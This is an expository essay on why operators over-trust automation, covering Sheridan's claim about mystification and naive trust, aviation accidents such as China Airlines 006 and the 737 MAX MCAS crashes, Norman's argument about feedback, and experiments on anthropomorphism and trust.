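# Over-trust in automation that people credit with more intelligence than it has

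## What Sheridan claimed and the work he was describing

Over-trust in automation means trusting a machine or program to do more than it can in the situation at hand. Automation here means anything that senses, decides or acts in place of a person on a defined task, such as an autopilot, a ship's navigation system or a program that recommends a decision. The operator is the person who remains responsible for the outcome. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have offered several explanations of why operators don't step in when they should. Some operators stop checking because the machine has worked well for years, and others have too much else to do.

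Thomas Sheridan, an engineer and applied psychologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), pointed to a different cause, people's mistaken beliefs about what machines understand. He argued that automation carries out whatever its designers and users set it to do, without understanding why they wanted it. Operators in awe of computers think they understand more than that, so when the machine does something odd, they assume it has a good reason and let it continue.

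### Supervisory control

Sheridan's early work concerned teleoperators, machines that let a person sense and handle things at a distance. In *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics*, Sheridan traces them to the 1940s, when engineers at Argonne National Laboratory built mechanical arms for handling radioactive material from outside a sealed cell. The operator moved one arm and the other copied it. This works poorly over distances long enough to delay the signals, because the operator sees the result of each movement late and has to make a small move, stop, and wait for the picture to catch up. Continuous force feedback makes the problem worse, because the delayed push on the operator's hand destabilises the motion. The delay became a practical problem on a real mission with the lunar craft Surveyor.

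Ferrell and Sheridan proposed a way around the delay in controlling remote machines in 1967. The operator would send the machine instructions about the task, and a computer there would carry them out using its own sensors. This helped even where there was no delay, since a gripper sometimes has to react faster than a distant person can to avoid a collision or keep hold of an object.

Sheridan called the arrangement supervisory control, by analogy with a person who directs a human subordinate. The supervisor passes down goals, constraints, plans and assumptions, and gets back reports of progress and difficulty. The analogy fits the division of labour well, but it fits less well when the orders are incomplete. A human subordinate fills the gaps from a general knowledge of what people want, whereas the computer has only its orders, sensors and program.

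The same kind of work spread to cockpits, factories and power plants. In *A Review of Human-Automation Interaction Failures and Lessons Learned*, a report for NASA, Sheridan and Nadler (2006) trace "the root problem" to the idea that automation simply replaces people. They argue that people stay, but their job changes from handling the process to supervising it. In *Automation*, an undated statement, Sheridan divides that job into six functions: planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing, intervening and learning from experience.

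Each of these functions depends on a correct idea of what information the machine has and takes into account. Suppose a pilot wants an autopilot to manage a descent. In planning, the pilot decides what to leave to the autopilot. In programming, a pilot who believes that it allows for high ground will not think to allow for it separately. Monitoring means comparing what the aircraft does with what the pilot expects it to do. If the aircraft turns unexpectedly, the pilot has to work out whether this is a fault or a sensible response to something out of view before deciding whether to intervene. In learning from the flight, a pilot with a false idea of the machine may remember a harmless error by the autopilot as skill.

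Sheridan and Nadler distinguished the operator's mental model of the process from the control software's own model, and either can diverge from the facts. Software that registers an aircraft as airborne when it is on the ground may raise the landing gear. A pilot who thinks the automation is in one mode when it has switched to another will give it the wrong commands. To catch the software's error, a person must know roughly what its model includes and omits. Sheridan called the art of inferring operators' mental models "still very primitive" and allowed that some people thought it impossible.

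How much the operator can still do about an error depends on how much has been left to the machine. Sheridan and Verplank drew up a scale of levels of automation in 1979, and Sheridan (2014), in *Automation as alien*, gives a nine-level version. At the lowest level the computer offers no help, and at level 9 it acts and ignores the human altogether. Accepting the machine's decision means something different at different levels. At level 5 the computer carries out its recommendation only if the human approves. At level 6 it allows a limited time for a veto, so the operator can accept by doing nothing. At level 7 it acts and then informs the human, so accepting means leaving the action uncorrected.

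### Trust and reliance

Writers on automation have used "trust" to mean an attitude, an intention or an act. In their research review *Trust in automation*, Lee and See separate these meanings using a framework from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances permit. They define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or automatic, will help achieve a person's goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is the behaviour of letting automation act or following its advice.

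Over-trust is the attitude of trusting a machine more than its abilities in a given situation justify. A pilot may be right to trust an autopilot in calm cruising flight and wrong to trust it as much when ice is building up on the wings. Over-reliance means relying on automation when it would be better to check it or act oneself, whatever the reason.

Over-trust and over-reliance can occur separately. An operator with five other jobs may let a system they doubt keep running because they have no time to check it. Another may trust a system far too much but hardly use it, because switching it on takes more effort than doing the task by hand. Lee and See list workload, self-confidence, time pressure and effort among the factors that affect whether people act on their trust. They also stress the opposite failure, in which people reject automation that would have helped them, as some paper mill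 operators did with automatic controllers.

Sheridan's claim starts with people's belief that automation knows, understands or takes account of more than it does, which can be called misattribution of intelligence. This belief may lead to over-trust, which may in turn lead to over-reliance. However, accident records usually contain much better evidence of what operators did than of what they believed about the machine.

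Sheridan's later definition of trust is less useful for testing this. Sheridan (2019), in *Individual Differences in Attributes of Trust in Automation*, defined trust as a propensity to submit to vulnerability and unpredictability and use the automation anyway, measured by stated intentions or actual use. If use is the measure of trust, anyone who relies on a machine trusts it by definition, so over-trust can't be distinguished from other causes of over-reliance.

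### How the claim developed

Sheridan was among the first to treat trust as a question for engineers. Lee and See credit him with arguing, in 1975 and again with Hennessy in 1984, that trust may mediate how people relate to automation as it does how they relate to each other. Sheridan recalls that one of his early papers, on military command and control, proposed seven attributes of trust. Five describe the machine: its statistical reliability, usefulness, robustness, understandability, and "explication of intent", which means telling the user what it will do next. The other two, familiarity and dependence, describe the user's relation to it. After years of working with a machine, a person can be very familiar with it and depend on it heavily while still understanding little about its decisions.

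In 1980 Sheridan published "Computer Control and Human Alienation" in MIT's *Technology Review*. He recalled in 2014 that the article described ways in which computer automation alienated its users, who often did not understand how it worked or why it was doing what it was doing, and did not quite trust it. He added that users admit it can do marvellous things but sometimes "expect it to know more than it really knows", which gets them into trouble, especially in off-nominal situations, those outside the conditions its designers built it for. Because he was recalling the article 34 years later, his account is better evidence of its theme than of its wording.

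It also describes an odd state of mind that is both wary and credulous. Both attitudes probably arise because someone who cannot see how a machine works has no good way to tell what it can and cannot do, and so may trust it too little or too much.

In the undated statement, Sheridan lists "user mystification and misplaced trust" as one of twelve forms of alienation. Others include unemployment, deskilling, erratic mental workload, intimidation by the computer's power and the abandonment of responsibility. Mystification was his word for awe at a computer's power that leads to naive trust in it. He presents it here as a social harm of automation and gives it no special role in explaining accidents.

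The fullest statement is a short section of the 2006 report headed "Mystification and Naive Trust". Sheridan and Nadler refer to Sheridan's 1992 book, *Telerobotics, Automation and Human Supervisory Control*, which includes a chapter on the social implications of the technology. They write that human supervisors sometimes become awed by the computer and even see it as "a kind of magical authority figure". Yet its operation is "singularly literal", and they illustrate the danger with a horror story, borrowed from the mathematician Norbert Wiener, about a talisman that grants wishes exactly as worded. The computer can seem faultless to a naive user, who can then attribute an unexpected result to its "superior wisdom". Sheridan and Nadler think such discrepancies are usually harmless but can endanger lives in complex and highly interconnected systems if people allow them to continue.

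In the same period, Sheridan returned to alienation in *Humans and Automation* (2002), where he discussed both misplaced trust and misplaced distrust. He also wrote a general review of human-automation interaction with the psychologist Raja Parasuraman. Sheridan and Nadler cite both works when they survey the literature on failures, and they use the 2002 book to describe the supervisor's job, but their passage on mystification is based on the 1992 book and on Wiener.

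Sheridan repeated the warning to pilots and air traffic controllers in a 2014 article for the magazine *HindSight*. He called automation "an alien being" and advised operators, among other things, to be conscious of what they can reasonably expect from it.

Sheridan's emphasis had shifted by 2019, when he argued that as automation becomes more "intelligent", trusting it will increasingly resemble trusting another person. He proposed judging it by attributes that a moral psychologist had used for people, such as care, fairness and loyalty. He gave these terms modest technical meanings. A caring system, for instance, would allow for its user's speed of response and programming errors. He also held that few users would be competent to understand a given system, and that with deep learning nobody could really follow how the automation reached its decisions. These arguments don't withdraw the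 older warning, but they are hard to reconcile with the insistence in 2006 that users accept the computer as a tool, because a user who asks whether a machine is loyal has already begun to think of it as more than that.

### The argument in four steps

Put in order, the claim is an argument with four steps:

1. Automation does what its designers and users set it to do, without understanding.
2. Operators credit it with more understanding than it has.
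3. They therefore put an unexpected action down to its "superior wisdom".
4. They accept undesirable behaviour uncritically.

Step 1 is a claim about machines, so testing it means examining how a particular system works. Steps 2, 3 and 4 are claims about what people believe, how they explain a surprise, and what they do next. Step 2 also depends on step 1, because judging whether people overestimate a machine requires knowing what it can do.

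Once an operator accepts step 2, the rest is fairly reasonable. If a machine did understand the situation better than its operator, an unexpected action would often be a sign that the operator had missed something, and deferring to the machine would be good policy. Because the mistake lies in the belief about the machine, the argument suggests that correcting that belief would also correct people's conduct, which makes it attractive in practice.

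But the links can fail. An operator may think highly of a machine and still treat a surprise as a malfunction, in which case step 2 holds but step 3 does not. An operator may also suspect there is a good reason for the action but check anyway.

A greater difficulty for Sheridan's account is that people can reach step 4 without going through steps 2 and 3. The 2006 report itself describes another route, in a list of observations that Sheridan and Nadler adapt from Asaf Degani, a NASA researcher. One observation is that users come to depend on highly reliable controls without always understanding their limitations, and may then ignore or misinterpret signs of abnormal behaviour. A good track record is enough to cause this, even if users feel no awe and have no belief that the machine is wise. An uncorrected error is therefore evidence for step 4 but, on its own, almost no evidence about whether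 steps 2 and 3 occurred.

Sheridan offers the argument as a practitioner's observation. He was well qualified to make it, as a private pilot, a former president of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society and, after retirement, a specialist in aviation human factors at the US government's Volpe Center. But in the passage on mystification he cites no experiment and no case of an operator who reasoned in this way. He writes cautiously that supervisors "sometimes" become mystified and that a discrepancy "can be" attributed to wisdom. Few would dispute that this sometimes happens, but he does not say how often, or whether it happens to trained operators as well as naive users. Sheridan and Nadler tabulate 38 failures with their judged reasons. Two are labelled as over-reliance and two as misunderstanding the automation, but none as mystification or naive trust.

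The example in the 2014 article, the 2013 crash of Asiana Airlines flight 214 at San Francisco, fits only part of the argument. Sheridan uses it to illustrate Wiener's point that a computer does what people program it to do, which may not be what they want. The pilot flying wanted a faster descent but selected an autopilot mode that began a climb, because the aircraft was below the altitude set in the system. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers to idle. That put the autothrottle, which adjusts engine power, into a mode where it no longer controlled airspeed. None of the three pilots involved noticed the change. The aircraft lost height and speed. The crew tried to abort the landing at 100 feet, but the landing gear and rear fuselage struck the seawall.

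Step 1 describes this case well. The automation followed its rules exactly, but the rules did not match what the pilot wanted. Step 2 may also apply, if the crew assumed that the system would keep controlling their speed. Step 3 is missing. The pilot evidently noticed only one surprising action, the climb, and he overrode it at once. The crew did not notice the dangerous change, so they could not have attributed it to the system's superior wisdom. Sheridan draws a lesson about training and complexity from the case, and asks whether the automation had become too complicated for busy operators to understand.

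## In what sense automation is unintelligent and single-minded

Sheridan's argument begins with the claim that automation does what its designers and users set it to do without understanding. This claim conflates three different faults. A machine may follow an instruction literally when the person who gave it meant something else. It may apply a criterion that omits something important. Or its sensors and software may represent a situation that doesn't exist, so that its response would be correct for that situation but it cannot detect the mistake.

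These faults need different remedies. Careful wording helps prevent misstated instructions, but it doesn't help a machine whose only sensor has failed. Operators can also misjudge each fault separately, by assuming that the machine knows what they meant, that it is looking after things nobody mentioned, or that it knows what is going on.

### Instructions carried out to the letter

Sheridan and Nadler took their horror story from Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in animals and machines. In *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), Wiener retells "The Monkey's Paw" by W. W. Jacobs. A sergeant-major back from India shows a working family a dried paw that grants three wishes to each of three owners. The father wishes for £200. Soon afterwards, a man from the factory where the son works tells the parents that their son has died in an accident there. The company accepts no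 responsibility but offers them £200. They wish their son back, hear a knock in the night, and use the last wish to send the ghost away.

Wiener considered magic dangerous because it is "singularly literal-minded". It grants what people ask for, even if they intended or should have asked for something else. He expected the same of automation, including machines that learn. A machine set to win a war game will pursue victory as its programmers defined it, even by exterminating its own side, unless they included survival in that definition. Wiener had already given this warning in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), and he meant it seriously. He thought it quite possible that the United States and the Soviet Union were toying with the idea of letting learning machines decide when to launch nuclear weapons.

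The paw is capable enough to bring about a death and a payment that matches the sum requested, and a more powerful paw would be no safer. Its fault is a lack of understanding of what people want, rather than a lack of ability.

Wiener also explained that the fault is most dangerous when a machine works towards a goal by an indirect route and nobody can inspect the result until the end. People usually compare their progress with what they expected and turn back if it looks wrong, but in this case they can't. The designers must therefore foresee every step, whereas a person can look some way ahead and adjust as difficulties arise. Wiener wrote that he would hate to ride in the first trial of a car steered by photoelectric devices unless it had a handle for taking over.

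The Asiana flight supports him on this point. The unwanted climb was a small, real example of getting what you asked for. It did little harm by itself because the pilot could see it and override it immediately.

### Criteria that leave something out

The wish for £200 also left out the son's life, so a literal instruction and an incomplete criterion are not sharply distinct. In practice, they differ because the person who makes a wish can reword it, while an autopilot's criterion is built in by its designers. That criterion may serve well for years, and what it omits may matter only when conditions change.

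This happened on China Airlines flight 006, a Boeing 747SP flying from Taipei to Los Angeles on 19 February 1985 with 274 people on board. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) reconstructs the sequence of events from the flight recorder.

The aircraft was cruising at 41,000 feet, about 300 nautical miles from San Francisco. One automatic system held the altitude and adjusted the throttles to hold the speed. The autopilot kept the aircraft on its track using the ailerons and spilers, the surfaces on the wings that control roll, but it could not move the rudder. After some turbulence, the first system moved the throttles forward to regain speed, but engine 4, the outermost on the right, did not respond. A minute and a half later it flamed out. The uneven thrust tended to turn and roll the aircraft to the right, and the autopilot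 turned the control wheel further and further left to compensate.

| Time | Control wheel | Bank | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:12:30 | 7° left | about 2° left | Engine 4 is running but not responding |
| 10:13:05 | about 20° left | 3° left | Engine 4 has flamed out |
| 10:13:43 | 22.9° left | about 3° left | The autopilot reaches its limit |
| 10:13:58 | about 22.9° left | level | The aircraft is rolling slowly right |
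| 10:14:33 | 22° left | 23° right | The captain has just released the altitude hold |
| 10:14:50 | 20° left, returning to centre | 64° right | The captain disconnects the autopilot |

In the next 33 seconds the aircraft fell more than 10,000 feet. It rolled through a full circle with its nose pointing as much as 68° below the horizon. The captain regained control at about 9,500 feet, after the aircraft came out of the clouds. Large parts of the tailplane had broken off, and two people were seriously injured.

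The autopilot met its criterion well until it reached the limit of its control. Between 10:11 and 10:14 the heading changed by only about 4°. However, the criterion did not include how much correction the autopilot was applying or how much it had left. The altitude hold had a similar gap. It kept holding 41,000 feet while the speed fell, although the aircraft's long-range cruising altitude on three engines was 37,000 feet. Each system also made it harder for the other to hold its target. According to the NTSB, rolling left to counter the lost thrust increased drag, which worsened the loss of speed. The recorder shows that the wheel had to turn further left as the aircraft slowed.

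Each system was single-minded in the sense that it responded only to the quantity it was set to hold, and not to anything else, including its effect on the other system. Part of the trouble was that the autopilot could not use the rudder, since rudder trim is enough to balance a failed outer engine, according to Boeing's training manual. But even with the rudder, the aircraft would probably have kept losing speed while the autopilot held it at 41,000 feet on three engines.

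The investigators said the probable cause was the captain's preoccupation with the malfunction and his failure to monitor his instruments. They listed his "over-reliance on the autopilot" as a contributing factor. Under Boeing's manual, pilots in this situation were to trim the rudder, disconnect the autopilot, finish trimming and then re-engage the autopilot. The captain left the autopilot on for 3 minutes and 40 seconds after the engine trouble began, and by then he was watching little except the airspeed.

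None of this establishes what he believed about the autopilot. The investigators wrote that he should have known it could not use the rudder, but that is a judgement about his training. He may have thought it could cope with a failed engine, or he may never have considered the matter. The flight recorder data would be the same either way. He eventually disconnected the autopilot to get the nose down faster, which doesn't show whether he had come to doubt how it was handling the roll.

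### A wrong model of the world

In *Wrong, Strong, and Silent*, Dekker and Woods (2024), who study safety in complex systems, give "literal-minded" a narrower meaning than Wiener did in the story of the paw. They call a machine literal-minded if it can't tell whether its model of the world matches the world it is actually in. Its actions suit the model, so if the model is wrong, they may be disastrous even when the goal was well chosen. Woods (2025) applies the same warning to AI agents.

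Their main example is MCAS, the manoeuvring characteristics augmentation system that Boeing added to the 737 MAX to bring the nose down if the aircraft pitched up too far. It moved the horizontal stabiliser, the large adjustable surface at the tail, whereas pilots control pitch from moment to moment with the smaller elevator behind it.

According to Dekker and Woods, for any input the pilot made with the elevator, MCAS could make one twice as large in the opposite direction with the stabiliser. It also moved the stabiliser faster than pilots could counter with the electric trim switches on the control column. It could switch off after 10 seconds, but it came on again 5 seconds later and repeated this cycle for as long as the sensor reading stayed in the range that triggered it.

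The MCAS software relied on a single sensor of angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. On Lion Air flight 610 in 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in 2019, the sensor indicated that the nose was too high, although the aircraft's attitude was normal. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

MCAS could not detect that its one source of information was false. Its goal was worded correctly, since a good pilot would also lower the nose of an aircraft that was pitching up dangerously, and its criterion did not need another term.

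The first of these accidents, the Lion Air crash, is a limiting case for Sheridan's argument. The pilots did not know that MCAS existed, because Boeing had not described it by name in the manuals or in training, so they could not have credited it with too much understanding. Automation without understanding can therefore kill people even if no operator misjudges it.

The Ethiopian crew had more information than the Lion Air pilots, but they still could not overcome the automation. By then, there was a recovery procedure in which pilots moved the stabiliser with a manual wheel. At the speed the aircraft had reached in its dive, aerodynamic forces made this impossible. The remaining option was to switch the electric trim back on, which also reactivated MCAS. Dekker and Woods call the result a "fight for control", which is the opposite of uncritical acceptance.

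If anyone trusted MCAS too much, it was the people who designed and approved it. In 2015 a Boeing representative asked whether the failure of one sensor could make the system respond wrongly, and Boeing's test pilots dismissed the concern. In Dekker and Woods's account, Boeing was trying to keep MCAS out of the aircraft's safety case, the formal argument that the aircraft is safe to fly, to avoid extra testing. They don't describe the engineers as being in awe of a computer.

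MCAS also exposes an ambiguity in Sheridan's first step, which refers to what "designers and users" set a machine to do. Designers and users can want different things, and MCAS carried out its designers' instructions against the efforts of the pilots using it. Less extreme versions are common in modern cockpits, where automation can change its own configuration in ways that go beyond the pilot's specific command. A pilot who knows that automation only follows instructions therefore still has to work out whether those instructions came from the pilot or the designers.

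People, like machines, can act on a false model of the world. During the China Airlines dive, both pilots concluded that their attitude indicators had failed, and the flight engineer decided that the other three engines had flamed out. The NTSB found that the indicators and those engines had been working. The captain recovered because he saw the horizon when the aircraft left the clouds, which gave him information independent of the instruments he had stopped believing. MCAS had no such second source. Literal-mindedness is therefore better understood as a matter of degree, which depends on how many independent ways a system has of discovering that it is wrong.

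Some observers see the 737 MAX's problem as a basic design error with a standard solution, which is to install more sensors and compare their readings. Dekker and Woods reply that a machine's model will always differ from the world, and that treating each accident as a separate engineering mistake hides the general risk. The observers are right about MCAS, because comparing two readings would have revealed a disagreement even though the software understood nothing. But a comparison catches only the kinds of error that someone thought to check for. Dekker and Woods offer little beyond examples to show how often such failures happen. Their accidents and losses in aviation, medicine and stock trading show that the problem is widespread but don't give a rate.

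### Lack of intelligence or lack of feedback

Donald Norman, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, San Diego, drew a different conclusion from the China Airlines accident. In *The "Problem" of Automation* (1989, published by the Royal Society in 1990), he argued that automation had reached an awkward intermediate level of intelligence. It could take over work that people used to do, but it could not handle every abnormality or keep people informed as human colleagues do. Norman thought designers should make it either less intelligent or more intelligent.

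He asks the reader to compare a captain who hands control to an autopilot with one who hands it to a first officer who flies by hand. From the captain's seat, both arrangements are automatic. But a first officer who had to hold the wheel further and further to the left would probably mention it and wonder aloud why. The autopilot compensated without alerting the crew, and by the time it reached its limit they had almost no time to work out what was wrong.

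A report that a crew filed with NASA in 1987 gives this some support. The autopilot of a three-engined airliner was quietly correcting for an imbalance caused by a fuel leak. The second officer noticed that one tank was losing fuel although all three engines were drawing from another, and he told the captain, who sent him to look at the wing. The captain did not notice until then that the control wheel was cocked to one side. When the crew disconnected the autopilot, the aircraft began to roll. The second officer had not understood what he saw, but telling the captain was enough to make the others investigate.

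In both incidents the pilots could have seen what the autopilot was doing, because it physically turned their own control wheel. Norman argues that nothing drew their attention to it. When Norman took part in an informal replay of the fuel leak in a NASA simulator, the second officer again failed to notice the wheel, although he had read the report of the original incident. This was only one trial, but it suggests that the cue was poor and that knowing about the danger was not enough to make up for it.

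Norman's remaining case involves no automation. In 1979 a commuter aircraft crashed on Cape Cod after its captain became incapacitated during the approach. The first officer called out that they were too low and got no answer. The captain, who was also president of the airline, rarely answered such calls, so his silence did not seem strange. United Airlines had run a simulator study in which captains pretended to become subtly incapacitated during an approach, and a quarter of the simulated aircraft hit the ground.

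Norman uses this case to show that poor communication can cause an accident even when no machine is involved. The case also weakens his comparison of the two captains, because a human colleague does not always speak up. The captain on Cape Cod had kept quiet on earlier flights too, when nothing was wrong with his mind. A simple gauge can give a crew a lot of information without understanding any of it. Intelligence and communication are therefore separate properties, and a machine may lack either one.

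Norman saw that automation's lack of intelligence and its single-mindedness are connected. He thought any competent programmer could make an autopilot report excessive use of the control wheel, but the next problem would involve another system and a slightly different anomaly. To recognise that fuel is leaving the wrong tank, a machine must represent what each control setting implies and reason about whether the readings fit. It must also select what to report. Designers had already added many alarms, each set off by one instrument passing one threshold, and these irritated crews as much as they informed them. Norman concluded that automation caused trouble because it was "not powerful enough", and in 1989 he said that nobody yet knew how to solve the general problem.

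The autopilot's silence explains the crew's failure in the China Airlines accident better than misattributed intelligence does. Sheridan's argument requires the automation to do something surprising that the operator can attribute to its superior wisdom. For nearly three minutes, the autopilot's corrections kept the aircraft from doing anything surprising. In the NTSB's words, the autopilot "effectively masked the approaching onset of the loss of control".

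The autopilot's silence explains the last part of the sequence less well. For 52 seconds before the captain disconnected the autopilot, the aircraft banked further and further right, and this showed on his attitude indicator, right beside the airspeed indicator he was staring at. Norman would answer that feedback was available but nobody attended to it. But if feedback counts as adequate only when someone notices it, every missed signal becomes a failure of feedback, and the diagnosis can never be wrong. It is more useful to ask whether a particular signal would have reached the captain in time for him to act on it. A spoken warning at 15° of wheel might well have done so, about half a minute before the autopilot reached its limit. Norman planned a formal experiment on his two captains, but in this paper they are only a thought experiment.

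Better feedback would not have been enough for the Ethiopian crew either. Dekker and Woods describe dangerous automation as strong, silent and difficult to direct. "Strong" means that people have given it authority, and "difficult to direct" means that it is hard to redirect or stop. Sheridan's argument includes none of these properties, although they largely determine whether an operator who correctly distrusts a machine can do anything about it.

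Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, including Woods, gave a similar account earlier in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (2013). They distinguish self-sufficiency, a machine's ability to look after itself in a given situation, from self-directedness, its freedom to act without outside control. They object to single scales of automation, such as Sheridan's levels, partly because a machine can be low on one property and high on the other, as MCAS was. They use "over-trust" for letting a machine act too freely in a situation beyond its capabilities, which is closer to over-reliance. They also argue that greater ability does not make up for poor communication, because even a machine whose freedom matches its competence causes trouble if the people working with it can't tell what it is doing or will do next.

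Sheridan's explanation still matters, because operators have to interpret the signals they receive. Suppose the China Airlines captain had noticed the control wheel at 20°. If he knew that the autopilot could not use the rudder, he would have seen that it was nearing the limit of what it could correct, but if he believed that it understood engine failures, he might have thought it was coping well. Norman himself says that people can correct their mental models of a machine only through the feedback they receive. A machine that gives no feedback therefore leaves an operator's overestimate of it in place, whatever caused it.

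Ordinary operation also does little to correct the belief that automation is more intelligent than it is. Bradshaw and colleagues point out that even a thermostat works well without supervision, as long as it stays in the conditions it was designed for. Most of an operator's experience comes from calm days with four working engines, when an autopilot that understood flight would look much the same as one that merely held a heading.

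## Why operators credit automation with more intelligence than it has

People say that a thermostat "thinks" the room is cold, or that an autopilot "wants" to stay at 41,000 feet, and usually they are not mistaken. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this way of predicting behaviour the intentional stance. Someone who adopts it treats a thing as if it had beliefs and goals, and expects it to do what an agent with those beliefs and goals would sensibly do. They could instead predict its behaviour from the physics of its parts or from its design, but both methods take more knowledge than most users have.

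Cappuccio, Galliott and Sandoval (2021), in *Mapping Meaning and Purpose in Human-Robot Teams*, argue that soldiers working with autonomous machines need to read the machines' behaviour in terms of goals and intentions because they have to coordinate quickly. They think suppressing this habit entirely would be neither possible nor convenient.

People go wrong when they credit a machine with beliefs it has no means of acquiring. Suppose someone sets a thermostat to 20°C. If they treat it as wanting 20°C and believing whatever its sensor registers, they will correctly predict when the heating comes on. They will also predict that a lamp beside the sensor will keep the heating off, because the thermostat "believes" the room is warm. But if they assume it also knows that everyone has gone out, they will wrongly expect it to save fuel.

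Pilots could have described the autopilot on China Airlines flight 006 in the same two ways. A pilot who thought of it as wanting to hold its track and noticing each small roll to the right would have correctly expected the control wheel to turn left. A pilot who thought it also knew that an engine had failed would have expected it to manage the failure. Both pilots describe the autopilot as if it had a mind, but only the second bases a prediction on knowledge it lacked. Operators can check for this mistake by asking which sensor or instruction could have supplied each thing they think the machine knows.

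Dennett held that a thing has beliefs if the intentional stance reliably predicts what it does, while other philosophers regard a thermostat's "beliefs" as a figure of speech. Sheridan's second step, that operators credit automation with more understanding than it has, doesn't depend on who is right. It requires only that operators make the same kind of mistake as the second pilot. Much of the research on the causes of this mistake measures something weaker, such as how people talk about machines or whether they are polite to them.

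### Awe and opacity

Sheridan thought people credit automation with too much intelligence because they are in awe of computers whose workings they can't follow. When people can't see why a machine has done something odd, its past successes make a good reason seem more likely.

The experiments closest to this idea concern unpredictability. In *Making Sense by Making Sentient*, Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues (2010) proposed that people see minds in things partly because they want to understand and control their surroundings. People know a lot about minds, so it is convenient to explain a puzzling thing by supposing that it has one.

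In the first study, 49 students rated how often their computers gave trouble and how far the machines seemed to have minds of their own. The two ratings rose together, with a correlation of 0.52. In a second group of 63, who rated whether their computers seemed to have beliefs and desires, the correlation was 0.34. Because unreliable computers may differ from reliable ones in other ways, the researchers then varied unpredictability themselves. They gave 32 people descriptions of 30 robotic gadgets, such as Clocky, an alarm clock that looks like a furry animal. Some read that they could program Clocky either to run away or to jump on them when they pressed snooze. Others read that it would do one or the other and that they could not choose which. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the unpredictable gadgets 2.02 on average for having minds, intentions and emotions, and the predictable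 ones 1.69.

This supports only half of Sheridan's argument. Puzzling behaviour made participants more willing to attribute a mind to gadgets, but they also rated the unpredictable gadgets as less efficient (3.34, against 4.11 for the predictable ones). People say a computer has "a mind of its own" when it doesn't do what they want. Waytz and colleagues cite a survey in which 79% of people said they scolded their computers when something went wrong and 73% said they cursed them. People don't usually treat an authority this way. The mind ratings were also near the bottom of the scale, after the researchers had asked participants to answer literally.

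Sheridan had in mind a computer that is both opaque and powerful, but the gadgets were not impressive machines. People may interpret an odd action differently when it comes from a system that has flown well for thousands of hours. Testing his account properly would mean varying the machine's record and its opacity separately, then asking people what they think it knows.

The last study in the same series suggests another way opacity could do harm. It found that seeing a thing as having a mind made it seem more predictable and understandable. A pilot who decides that the autopilot "knows what it's doing" may feel that its behavior has been explained and stop looking for the cause, even without being in awe of it.

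### Anthropomorphism

The desire to understand is one part of a broader theory of anthropomorphism, the attribution of human characteristics, especially minds, to things that are not human. Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo set out the theory in *On seeing human* (2007) to explain why people do this much more in some circumstances than in others. They named three factors:

- **Available knowledge.** People reason about unfamiliar things from what they know about people, and human features such as a face or a voice bring that knowledge to mind.
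- **The wish to understand and predict.** This grows when something behaves unexpectedly or when predicting it correctly matters more.
- **The wish for company.** Lonely people are more likely to see minds in pets and gadgets.

The first factor works by inference from what people already know. *Anthropomorphizing Technology*, a review of research relevant to children's use of voice assistants, divides this knowledge into what people know from being human and what they have learned about others. In Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me*, Epley says people have only a human lens through which to view the world.

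According to the theory, trained operators' strong reasons to predict their machines correctly should encourage anthropomorphism. But training also gives them another way to understand a machine, and Waytz and colleagues allow that people who have a more suitable concept may use that instead. A pilot who knows what the autopilot controls has less need to imagine that it has a mind. The theory therefore predicts the most misattribution where operators have much at stake and understand the system poorly.

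The best-known experiment on how anthropomorphism affects trust is reported in *The Mind in the Machine* (Waytz, Heafner and Epley, 2014). The researchers randomly assigned 100 people to drive one of three cars in a simulator. The first was an ordinary car. The second could control its own steering and speed, and an experimenter read a script describing its features, suggesting when to use them and telling the driver what was about to happen. The third had the same self-driving features, but the researchers called it Iris, referred to it as female and played recordings of a human voice giving much the same script at set times.

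Everyone drove two courses of about six minutes each. After the first, they rated the car from 0 to 10 on its intelligence, its awareness of its surroundings, its ability to anticipate events and its ability to plan a route. They also answered eight questions about trust. Near the end of the second course, another vehicle pulled out and hit them. The researchers designed the collision to be unavoidable and clearly the other driver's fault. Only one participant, in an ordinary car, avoided it. The researchers took calmness as a sign of trust, so they measured each driver's change in heart rate and asked 42 students to judge from video how startled the drivers looked.

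| Measure | Ordinary car | Self-driving car | Self-driving car named Iris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated mental abilities (0 to 10) | 2.63 | 5.86 | 7.30 |
| Trust, as reported by drivers | −0.60 | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| Calmness in the collision | −0.23 | −0.35 | 0.39 |
| Overall trust | −0.52 | 0.09 | 0.41 |
| Blame for the vehicle and its makers | −0.60 | 0.47 | 0.11 |
| Time spent looking away | 0.1% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

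The trust, calmness and blame scores are standardised, so zero is roughly the average for all participants. Overall, participants trusted Iris significantly more than the unnamed self-driving car, which they trusted more than the ordinary one. They also blamed Iris less than the unnamed car for the collision. Waytz and colleagues interpret this as people treating Iris like a competent driver who was hit by someone else. A statistical analysis was consistent with the idea that participants trusted a car more because they rated its mental ability higher. In Slate (2014), Waytz concluded that people are "exceedingly willing" to grant such cars humanlike intelligence.

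The first row of figures matters most for Sheridan's second step. Iris and the unnamed car had identical abilities, yet drivers rated Iris almost a point and a half higher, so at least one group misjudged its car. The researchers had no correct score to compare with the ratings, so the experiment can't show which group was wrong, and the drivers of the unnamed car may have underestimated it.

Besides sounding human, the voice also told drivers what was about to happen, and one of the four questions was how well the car could anticipate events. In the other self-driving group, the experimenter gave the same information. Drivers could reasonably conclude that a car which announces events has detected them, although Iris was only playing recordings on a schedule. This misattribution matters because it credits the car with information it did not have. But the cause may have been what the voice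 said rather than how human it sounded, in which case a flat synthetic voice making the same announcements might have had the same effect.

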